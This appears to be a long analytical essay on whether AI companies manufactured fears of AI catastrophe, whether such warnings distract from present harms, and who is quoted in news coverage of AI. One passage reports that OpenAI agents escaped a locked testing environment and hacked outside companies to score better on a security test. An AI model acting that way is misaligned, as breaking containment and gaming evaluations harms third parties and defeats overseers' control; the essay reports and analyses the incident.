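Marres and colleagues consulted British experts on AI and society through a questionnaire, an analysis of social media and a workshop. They found that civil society groups answered the industry by publicising incidents such as demonstrations of bias, accidents and staff walkouts. These incidents let people connect a technical claim with a particular injury and with wider problems such as corporate power. The researchers did not conclude that the public debate is a sham, but because the participants were experts, the study can't show how far ordinary citizens joined in.

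The critics' charge combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that the companies invented the fear, the second is that they spread it for gain, and the third, the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of extinction draws concern away from AI's present harms. Critics mostly make the second and third claims. Kayser-Bril accuses executives of borrowing images from *Terminator* and *The Matrix*, not of inventing the fear.

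### A fear older than the companies

The idea that machines could escape human control is decades older than OpenAI, founded at the end of 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should then expect the machines to take control. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better ones, so it would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to remain under control.

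Boasting about AI is just as old. Bender and Hanna, in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, trace it to the field's beginnings and the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Ballatore and Natale argue that disputes over the "thinking machine" have helped keep the myth of AI alive since the late 1950s. On their account, controversy raised the field's standing long before companies sold chatbots. This supports part of the critics' case about motive but undermines any claim that today's companies started the hype.

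In some cases, the fear predates the company. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016, well before he co-founded the company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative American site, is inconsistent about which created the other. It calls Anthropic the creature of a movement, then calls the AI safety industry a creature of Amodei and his associates. The dates favour the first description, although money and staff have since moved in both directions between the company and the movement.

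The two public appeals that brought the fear to a mass audience came from non-profit organisations. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 people signed it (Goudarzi, 2023). They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and engineers from Google and DeepMind, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. The institute had already issued a similar warning in 2015, according to Coyne's *Using AI to cheat* (2023).

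The charge of corporate messaging fits the letter poorly. A copy on Longterm Wiki says that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and raises propaganda and job losses alongside loss of control. One academic signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he wanted to alert the public, and that the technology's unexpected acceleration had changed his mind within a year.

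The Center for AI Safety published the other appeal, a single sentence calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, on 30 May 2023. Goudarzi counts more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a professor emeritus at Toronto whose research underlies much of modern AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor writing in Undark, also lists a sitting member of Congress and a former state supreme court justice. Kayser-Bril describes the appeal as a letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out most of the people who signed it.

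The chief executives of the leading laboratories did not sign the call for a six-month pause, which would have cost their companies money. Several of them did sign the May sentence, which committed nobody to anything. They took up an existing idea in the form that required least of them and made it more prominent. Von der Leyen might not have repeated the warning if only academics had issued it, but no one can now check.

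Warnings about AI have not come to depend on the executives' support either. A later statement from the Future of Life Institute called for safeguards on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists former US national security adviser Susan Rice, historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Prince Harry and Meghan among the statement's supporters.

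### What a warning can earn

Calo gives two reasons why people who profit from AI might talk about extinction. It requires fewer staff and less money than repairing bias or compensating displaced workers. It is also good marketing, because it implies that AI is powerful and that businesses and governments that ignore it risk being left behind. Calo knows many of the people who signed the May statement and thinks most of them are sincere. But he argues that sincere people also respond to incentives, and points out that Altman, who signed the statement, also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if regulation became too heavy.

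Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the sales argument more bluntly in September 2026. He said AI laboratories stress security problems because they plan to sell security products. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Huang has his own interest, since Nvidia would presumably sell fewer chips if the AI race slowed.

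Other critics think AI companies want regulation itself. Rules that demand audits, security teams and long risk assessments burden a company with tens of billions in revenue less than they burden a newcomer. The Hot Air essay claims that the bodies likely to do the auditing have financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so the company would in effect be supervising its competitors. This allegation is partisan, and the funding records are more direct evidence on it than the essays are.

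The tobacco comparison and the complaint about rigged rules predict different behaviour, though critics often combine them. Companies that talk about extinction to escape regulation would resist binding law and offer voluntary promises, whereas companies that do so to burden their rivals would lobby for binding law. In 2023 some companies' behaviour fitted the first prediction, with voluntary commitments in Washington and Altman's threat to leave Europe. In 2026 Anthropic's behaviour fits the second better. If critics switch between the two explanations as the evidence changes, nothing the companies do could prove them wrong.

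None of this shows whether the danger is real. Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to a *Nature* editorial that compared warnings about extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He recalls the managers who overruled engineers' warnings that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*. He says good safety procedures disregard attacks on a messenger's motives unless those motives affect the credibility of the advice. AI companies' motives plainly do affect the credibility of their advice, which is a reason to seek advice from people with less at stake. Price's argument is still a good reason not to dismiss a warning just because the messenger has a motive.

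### The appeals of 2026

Amodei complained in January 2026 that "doomerism", often expressed in language that recalled religion or science fiction, had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then been replaced by talk of opportunity. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, he wrote that the technology "doesn't care about what is fashionable". The mood changed again in July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman paused OpenAI's model training and said the industry might have to pace its development so that society could adapt.

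A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories included senior executives, and Willison (2026) names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

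*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the statement's list of signatories from the first day. Of the 1,134 people on it, 267 withheld their names. Nearly a quarter of the signatories evidently saw some risk in being identified, whether from their employer, future employers or strangers online. This is modest evidence of sincerity, since signing should have been safe if the statement were a marketing exercise. However, many of the signatories who gave their names presumably own shares whose value depends on how important people think AI is.

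In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive went further than the employees and called for a slowdown now. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly building their successors and that the swarm of agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet in six to twelve months. His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. The last step was coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

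Amodei also wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He and Calo agree about the state of the technology in 2023, when Calo wrote that there was no obvious path from existing models to a system that could get around every attempt to contain it. Three years later, a group of agents had got around one such attempt. This is far from proving the extinction scenario, but it makes it harder to call every warning speculative.

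Altman endorsed the essay within a day and promised to admit evaluators too, though he saw no need to wait for an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis said the direction was correct and promoted his own proposal for an industry standards body. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but insisted that the technology must not be controlled by a handful of companies.

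David Sacks, an investor and frequent critic of Amodei, asked what was stopping the companies from slowing down on their own. The usual answer is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories each earn 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, but if only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn 2, though both would prefer 3. A company in that position could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down alone.

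But an insincere market leader would ask for the same rule. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. The leader loses least if every company has to slow down. Amodei himself said one advantage of coordinated pacing was that developers could do safety work without giving up their commercial position.

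Actions that set a company back without binding its rivals are better evidence. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists several that Amodei announced in late November. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security. It began a trial rule that staff must wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research the capabilities of the next one, and it moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to safety and alignment. All this comes from the company's own account, and six weeks is short compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the danger. The delay also shows that a leading company can slow down a little on its own, which partly answers him.

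At the same time, he proposed binding law that would, among other things, let regulators block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless they had matching safeguards. Such thresholds would bind Anthropic and OpenAI before anyone else, which counts against the idea that the rules exist only to hold back smaller firms. A smaller firm that reached the threshold would still have to meet the same requirements, with less money to pay for them. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal to relax competition rules "a cartel by any other name".

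Commercial interest is easier to see in Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 supporters of these models published a letter defending them, which Willison notes Anthropic did not sign. In its own statement, Anthropic warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and demanded a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic said it had never sought a ban on open-weight models. The security argument may be right, but a crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic's main product from imitation.

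The AI industry is divided over these warnings. Huang and Gomez oppose Amodei, and Andreessen helps fund the pro-industry network Leading the Future. Within OpenAI, the chief executive has endorsed pacing while the president funds the same network. The most powerful governments did not welcome the warnings either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. A citizen who fears AI therefore agrees with some powerful people and disagrees with others, so it is less likely that she holds her view because she never heard the alternative.

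### Does one fear drive out another?

The distraction hypothesis starts from the fact that attention is limited. Calo writes that people could in theory attend to both distant and present dangers, but money and attention run out in practice, and the May statement acknowledged this by using the word "priority". A report by the research project Shaping AI identifies some of the issues that could have lost attention. It found that expert controversies from 2012 to 2022 included facial recognition in schools and policing, misinformation, biased systems, data taken without consent and the exploitation of workers.

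Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the hypothesis on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants altogether, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran the first on 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third on 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing their predictions after seeing the results.

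The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened.

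As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis were true, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed relative to the control group.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms after existential headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
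|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability (scale of 1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

P is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The values here are corrected for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if all 69 were false.

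Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, although only the one in Study 1 is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in Study 2. People who had read about extinction thought that bias or job losses would matter somewhat less if they happened, as the critics fear. This result easily met the usual threshold for statistical significance before the correction but narrowly missed it afterwards. Study 3 did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in that study between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely.

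Chance alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap between the two studies. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, which might matter. The questionnaires also differed, because each person in Study 2 rated one statement from each category of risk, while everyone in Study 3 rated all of them. Reading a list of immediate harms could remind people of those harms and cancel a distraction that would otherwise have appeared. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which their data support better than the flat denial in their title.

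Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They did so in 2024, after a year in which statements about extinction had received heavy news coverage. Even if those statements had displaced some concern about present harms before the experiments began, much of it must have remained.

The experiments leave much of the charge untested. They measure how reading five headlines once affects members of an online panel a few minutes later. Participants could read about extinction without giving up other stories, whereas a newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about a faulty benefits system. A reader who never learns of the faulty system won't rank it lower on a questionnaire that describes it, but she won't think of it unprompted, and the study did not have participants list their worries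 on their own. Other experiments on the framing of AI have similar limits.

A survey of citizens also cannot show how legislators divide their time, which is the main complaint of Kayser-Bril, Hanna and Bender. Government action in 2023 provides mixed evidence. The British government focused its AI Safety Summit that November mainly on the dangers of frontier models, while President Biden's October executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Kayser-Bril's account of the AI Act describes a sequence of events, which does not prove causation, and European companies and governments had reasons to weaken the law that were unrelated to extinction. Settling the question would require comparing committee hearings, amendments and staff time before and after May 2023.

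### How fast to run

AI companies did not invent the fear of AI catastrophe. They took up an old idea, and from 2023 their leaders gave it a prominence that its earlier advocates could not. Some of the companies benefit from it, in prestige and possibly in favourable rules, but the sacrifices they have begun to accept and the disagreements among them make it implausible that gain is their only motive. Warnings about extinction do not reliably make people less worried about present harms, so the simplest form of the distraction hypothesis fails. It remains unclear whether the warnings displace those harms in news coverage and parliamentary debate.

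Company influence is clearer in the proposed remedies than in the fear itself. On 4 September 2026, eight days before Amodei's essay, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI sent a letter to the companies. In it, they urged the laboratories to work together and described coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier" as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Company employees had put that phrase into circulation in July. The lawmakers may have chosen it because they agreed with it or because they were addressing the people who had coined it, but in either case they were asking companies to adopt a solution that came from the companies' own staff.

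Three years earlier, in its reply to the pause letter, DAIR (2023) had objected to treating AI development as a fixed path on which "our only choice is how fast to run". It wanted artists and gig workers to have a say in what gets built. Most of the argument that followed Amodei's essay was about how fast AI should be developed and who should control the pace.

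## Whose voices and frames fill news coverage of AI?

Most people who heard about that dispute over pace probably heard about it from reporters, who chose whom to quote. Counting who is quoted and which risks the stories cover is one way to check how far the press meets Habermas's standard of independence from business and government.

### After Congress fell silent

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the American political scientist W. Lance Bennett introduced the idea of indexing. In his version, leading news organisations fit the voices in their stories and editorials to the range of mainstream government debate.

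Nobody has to plan indexing, because it gives reporters a rule of thumb they can defend to an editor, an owner or an angry reader. They can say that their job is to report what the government is doing and let voters react. Bennett once suggested to the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw that the network had dropped the El Salvador story as soon as Congress agreed on a policy there. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

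Bennett thought it reasonable for officials to have the largest say unless official debate shut out a stable majority of the public or officials' own conduct was in doubt. In those cases, he wanted reporters to bring in polls, opposition groups and academics.

His test case was American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. For three years the House of Representatives resisted President Reagan's requests for military aid, and polls showed a solid majority against it. The House approved the aid in 1986, after a campaign that portrayed vulnerable members as soft on communism. Two coders read summaries of 2,148 articles and editorials in *The New York Times* from January 1983 to October 1986. For each opinion, they recorded who voiced it and whether it supported the policy, opposed it or was divided.

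Of 889 opinions in the news reports, 604 (68%) came from US officials. Only 139 came from Americans outside government, many of them presidential candidates. After the House dropped its opposition, opponents from outside government almost disappeared from the newspaper, although most of the public still agreed with them.

Bennett wrote about governments and expected the range of voices to be narrowest on subjects like foreign policy. Frontier AI resembles foreign policy in that outsiders can see little of it directly. A company knows how it trained a model and what its internal tests found. It also decides which journalists and evaluators may try an unreleased system and when to announce it, so a reporter on deadline who wants details has to go to the company.

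AI companies are rivals and often disagree in public, so journalists who indexed their coverage to the companies' views would include a wider range of opinion than if they indexed it to a united government's. They would still exclude people whose opinion no company or party holds. Indexing would also have made journalists more likely to quote advocates of a slowdown after Amodei asked for one in September 2026, even if those advocates were saying nothing new. Nobody appears to have tested that prediction yet.

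### Companies, and the professors who work for them

British news coverage of AI relied on industry well before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Philip Howard and Nielsen, analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the unique sources came from industry. The coverage often repeated self-interested claims about AI's value and gave little attention to public action. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination.

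Academics made up about 17% of the sources, but a follow-up suggests that many of them did not supply an independent view. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Companies may have made these scholars famous, or hired scholars who were already famous.

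Interviews with British technology journalists explain some of the concentration. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Others admitted to taking quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles and rewriting the text around them. Five newspapers that run the same quotation have not each checked it, so their agreement is no better evidence than the copied votes in Page and Shapiro's jury.

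In a US study, *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) analysed news coverage and the cues that elites gave the public, then ran a survey experiment on three themes prominent in the media over the previous year: racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models. Critics say that talk of extinction hides harms of this kind. The prominence of these themes counts against the idea that the warnings of 2023 drove present harms out of the news, although the themes may have been even more prominent without the warnings.

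Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted voices in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people it mentioned came from civil society organisations.

The most detailed recent count comes from Germany. In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) collected 905 articles about ChatGPT and similar tools, published in ten newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. Software picked out people's names, then a coder kept those who were quoted and classified them by employer and kind of expertise. That left 1,247 speakers, counting each person once per article.

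Companies and scientists each made up about 30% of the speakers. But 54 of the 372 scientists did their research for organisations with interests of their own, such as Google DeepMind. Counting all 54, about 4% of the speakers, as company voices would turn the tie into a company lead of 34.4% to 25.5%. Lüders and colleagues caution that some of the 54 may not have worked for companies.

| Count | News sample | What it counts | From companies | From elsewhere |
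|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months | Unique sources | 33% | Academics 17% |
| Barakat | *The New York Times*, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | All other sectors 33% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, November 2022 to April 2024 | People quoted on language models | 30%, or 34% with company-tied scientists | Scientists 30% (26% without those ties), politics 12%, education 6%, culture 6% |

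National habits probably don't explain the whole gap between 67% and 30%. The German researchers excluded articles that weren't about text-generating AI, and many of the remaining articles were about people using it. Barakat's sample was looser. It included a story about the social media company X suing a group that studies hate speech, and such a story would naturally quote technology companies. Her article gives neither the number of stories nor any measure of agreement between coders. An earlier American count, cited by Lüders and colleagues, found business sources in 64.7% of 399 newspaper articles, but that is a share of articles, so an article that quotes one executive and four critics counts fully towards it.

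Politicians are scarce in AI coverage. They and other political speakers made up 12% of speakers in the German coverage, whereas officials supplied 68% of the opinions in the Nicaragua stories Bennett studied. AI coverage in the chatbot's first year and a half was therefore not indexed to government in his original sense. Companies came closest to the position officials held in his study, though in Germany they shared it with scientists.

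Ordinary people are harder to count because Lüders and colleagues group them with some business people. The category covers speakers who use AI or live with its effects but have no expertise in it, and such speakers dominated coverage in the first months after ChatGPT's release. From July to September 2023, about half of the company representatives the newspapers quoted were in this category because they were describing how they used the technology. A company representative in these figures may therefore be a manager whose firm subscribes to a chatbot.

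Speakers' expertise matters as much as their employer. Lüders and colleagues found 301 speakers who build AI applications, about four-fifths of them from the for-profit sector. Another 182 assess AI's effects on society, a group that includes lawyers, ethicists and the novelist John Grisham. Only 150 study how AI itself works, so readers had the fewest people to consult for an independent opinion on whether a model could do what its maker claimed. The coders' agreement on this classification fell short of the usual standard for firm conclusions, so the exact figures are tentative.

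The German data also allow a rough test of indexing. In April 2023, just after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, developers and assessors of AI overtook its everyday users in the news. Bennett's hypothesis would predict this, since the letter made AI a subject of dispute among elites. From July to September, however, assessors also outnumbered developers, and Lüders and colleagues know of no event in AI that would explain it. Reporters may have sought out critics without an elite dispute to prompt them, or the spring dispute may have continued. The shift could also be due to chance, since the August data include only about 53 speakers.

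### Quoted but not believed

In January 2023 the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* quoted Altman warning that ChatGPT was still very limited, but good enough at some things to give a misleading impression of greatness. Lüders and colleagues use the quotation to illustrate their coding. In a source count it adds one to the industry's total, even though Altman was playing down his own product. A former employee who leaks internal documents to a reporter also appears in many counts as an industry source.

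Besides identifying each speaker, coders can note where in the article she appears, whether anyone disputes what she says, and who has the last word, which readers may take as the verdict. Suppose an article quotes a company three times on the safety of its new model, then ends with one quotation from a researcher who got past the safeguards in an afternoon. The company has 75% of the quotations, but the researcher has the last word and may well feature in the headline.

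Barakat comes closest to this kind of analysis. She found that *The New York Times* tended to call people from the industry "AI experts", whereas one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The story about X quoted the head of the group that X had sued, then moved on to Elon Musk's other lawsuits. In her examples, the critics had even less standing than their small share of quotations suggests. But she chose the examples to illustrate a pattern and did not count how often it occurred.

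Coders usually rate the tone of an article or statement as positive, negative or mixed, and a second coder repeats part of the work to check that they agree. They also need to decide what the tone is about. The sentence "This model finds security holes faster than any human team" praises the model but may alarm computer users. Bennett avoided this problem because his coders judged opinions on a single policy, whereas AI coverage has no single subject for coders to judge.

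Researchers tend to use software to analyse news coverage of AI because there is too much to read closely. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) gathered 293,729 articles on generative AI from mainstream European media between January 2022 and July 2025. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* reduces the work by analysing only headlines, 20,581 of them from August 2024 to July 2025, but headlines don't show whose view an article ends with.

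A source's prominence and the tone of its coverage do not show how much audiences trust it. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) compared 6,006 articles from 45 countries, published between January and June 2026, with a survey in 19 countries. Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in the articles and generated the most positive coverage, but they were among the sources that respondents trusted least for information on AI. Respondents trusted academics most, although academics were often more critical. The study comes from CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients and advises them on how to communicate about AI. The finding about chief executives is unflattering to those clients, which makes it somewhat more credible.

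### Jobs, cheating and fraud

Sanchis sorted the objections to AI in the coverage by type. General ethical concerns made up 32%, job losses 13%, monopoly power 9%, military use and privacy 8% each, and bias 3%. The coverage of monopoly power suggests that AI companies don't dictate which dangers the press covers, since one would expect few such stories if they did. The low share for bias gives some support to those who say that discrimination gets too little attention.

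That list has no separate category for extinction. Sanchis tracked stories that presented AI as an existential threat or as out of control, but neither theme was among the four leading themes she names for early 2026: productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race between countries. Loss of human oversight was the dominant risk in 2025, but a year later attention had shifted to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her sample ends just before OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment in July, so the balance may have changed again.

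Optimistic articles fell from 57% of coverage in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026. British television and radio seem to be gloomier. Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative* describes a study of UK broadcasting in which job loss dominated 52% of segments about the workplace, while productivity gains appeared in 15%. In coverage of education, ChatGPT accounted for 70% of mentions, almost entirely as a means of cheating, and positive uses accounted for under 5%. Scams and fraud made up 14% of finance coverage, while efficiency, which is what AI companies sell to banks, barely came up. Broadcasters passing on the industry's message would be unlikely to produce these figures, but the figures don't suggest a preoccupation with frontier risk either.

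Comparisons between countries need care because a few outlets can dominate a country's sample. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorts English-language articles from several countries by the type of risk they cover. *The Guardian* supplied 38% of the British articles and *The Times of India* 47% of the Indian ones, so a difference between Britain and India in this data could largely reflect differences between the two newspapers. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, which covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets on three continents and in the Middle East, language that gives AI a human-like mind varied more by outlet than by region. Such language was not the dominant way of describing the technology.

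News coverage also influences what experts count as a risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that many sources in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, are newspaper articles. If no reporter covers a harm, researchers who rely on the database may overlook it.

### Licences, grants and lawsuits

AI companies now pay some of the organisations that report on them. In December 2023 the German publisher Axel Springer agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism for payment. The *Financial Times*, News Corp, *The Atlantic* and Vox Media made similar agreements in spring 2024. A publisher that depends on this income has a reason not to offend the company paying it, although *The Atlantic* published an essay by one of its editors calling its own agreement a devil's bargain.

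No study appears to have shown that these agreements change coverage. The German sample could be used for a first test, because Axel Springer owns two of the ten titles, *Bild* and *Die Welt*, and signed its agreement about three and a half months before the sample ends. Researchers could compare those two titles with the other eight before and after the agreement. But the sample probably includes only a few dozen articles that the two published after the agreement, which is too few to detect anything but a very large change.

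Other publishers went to court, including *The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, days before the period that Barakat studied. Its reporters still relied on industry sources, who made up two-thirds of the people they quoted. Barakat has no figures from before the lawsuit, so whether it made the coverage harsher or more cautious is unknown. In 2025 the newspaper licensed its articles to Amazon, so it was earning money from one AI company while suing others.

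Donors also pay for reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds fellows who work in established newsrooms, and its own donors have included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for research on catastrophic risks from AI. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit, gives reporters grants to investigate AI's effects. According to *The AI stories we tell* (2026), Joanna Kao, a senior editor at the Pulitzer Center, complained in March 2026 that journalists use "AI" as a catch-all without explaining which technology they mean. No study seems to have compared the stories of grant-funded reporters with those of their colleagues. Such a study would have to account for the interest in AI that fellows already had when they applied.

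Some newsrooms have published stories that AI companies plainly did not want. In 2023 *Time* reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text. It later reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI employees who left without promising not to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition. Less than two weeks after Vox's first article, its parent company announced its licensing agreement with OpenAI.

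The Vox case shows that a publisher close to a deal can still print damaging news about its future partner. It doesn't show how many stories editors elsewhere decided not to pursue, and no study has measured that. Investigations like these get around the companies' control of the facts by relying on documents and former employees rather than press officers. But they take time that the journalists Brennen and colleagues interviewed said they didn't have.

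### Readers

A content analysis usually gives an unread article the same weight as one that a million people read. In Zaller's terms, it describes the messages in circulation but doesn't measure whether people receive or accept them. Sanchis found that public trust in AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026 while signs of trust in the coverage declined. The coverage of autonomous weapons was overwhelmingly negative, and more than a third of her respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with them.

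Sanchis suggests that people draw on their everyday experience of AI as well as on headlines. They may also follow podcasts and local outlets that no sample includes, or read the critical stories and disagree. Counting more quotations won't show which of these explanations is right. To learn whether a newspaper's choice of sources changes readers' opinions, researchers have to give different readers different versions of the same story.

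## Do messages change what people think about AI in experiments?

Researchers have run these comparisons for several years, mostly in online surveys. Most studies find that a message about AI can change the answers people give a few minutes later. Very few have tested messages from a named AI company or government, although that would be the most direct test of whether companies and governments steer public opinion.

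Suppose a researcher running a survey experiment recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns half to read an article warning about AI, while the other half read nothing. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in age, party loyalty and what they had already heard about AI. If 56% of the readers then support a licensing law, compared with 50% of the others, the article probably caused the difference. Chance can also produce a difference, but with groups this large it would rarely exceed about four points.

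### The argument and the name attached to it

When Sam Altman says that powerful AI models should need a licence, he gives people a reason (framing) and tells them where the head of OpenAI stands (an elite cue). Either might change someone's mind, and a study that presents both together can't separate their effects.

Researchers need four versions of a message to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who makes it. Suppose 50% of people support licensing when they see only the proposal, 58% when they also read an unsigned argument for it, 52% when they learn that Altman supports it but read no argument, and 60% when they read the argument under his name. A researcher who compared only the first and last groups would find a ten-point effect and might credit it to Altman, although the argument accounts for eight of those points.

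Experiments on AI have mostly varied the argument people read. On other issues, political scientists often test cues, such as which party supports a policy. Ma and Miles (2025), for example, randomly varied which American party supported a hypothetical free trade agreement. People were significantly less likely to support the agreement if they read that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it.

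### Good news and bad news

For an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. One group read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another read a 405-word article that covered the same subjects pessimistically, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

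The pessimistic article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points, and the optimistic one raised them by 0.40. The pessimistic article raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the optimistic one did not reduce it. The pessimistic article also slightly lowered people's trust in science and made them more eager for scientists to understand future problems before releasing more AI applications.

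Two details call for some caution. The researchers removed anyone in the two reading groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but they could not screen the control group this way because it had no article. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient than the control group, which weakens the random assignment. The published text also gives the same estimates (+0.24 and −0.67) for support for developing AI as for the belief that its benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

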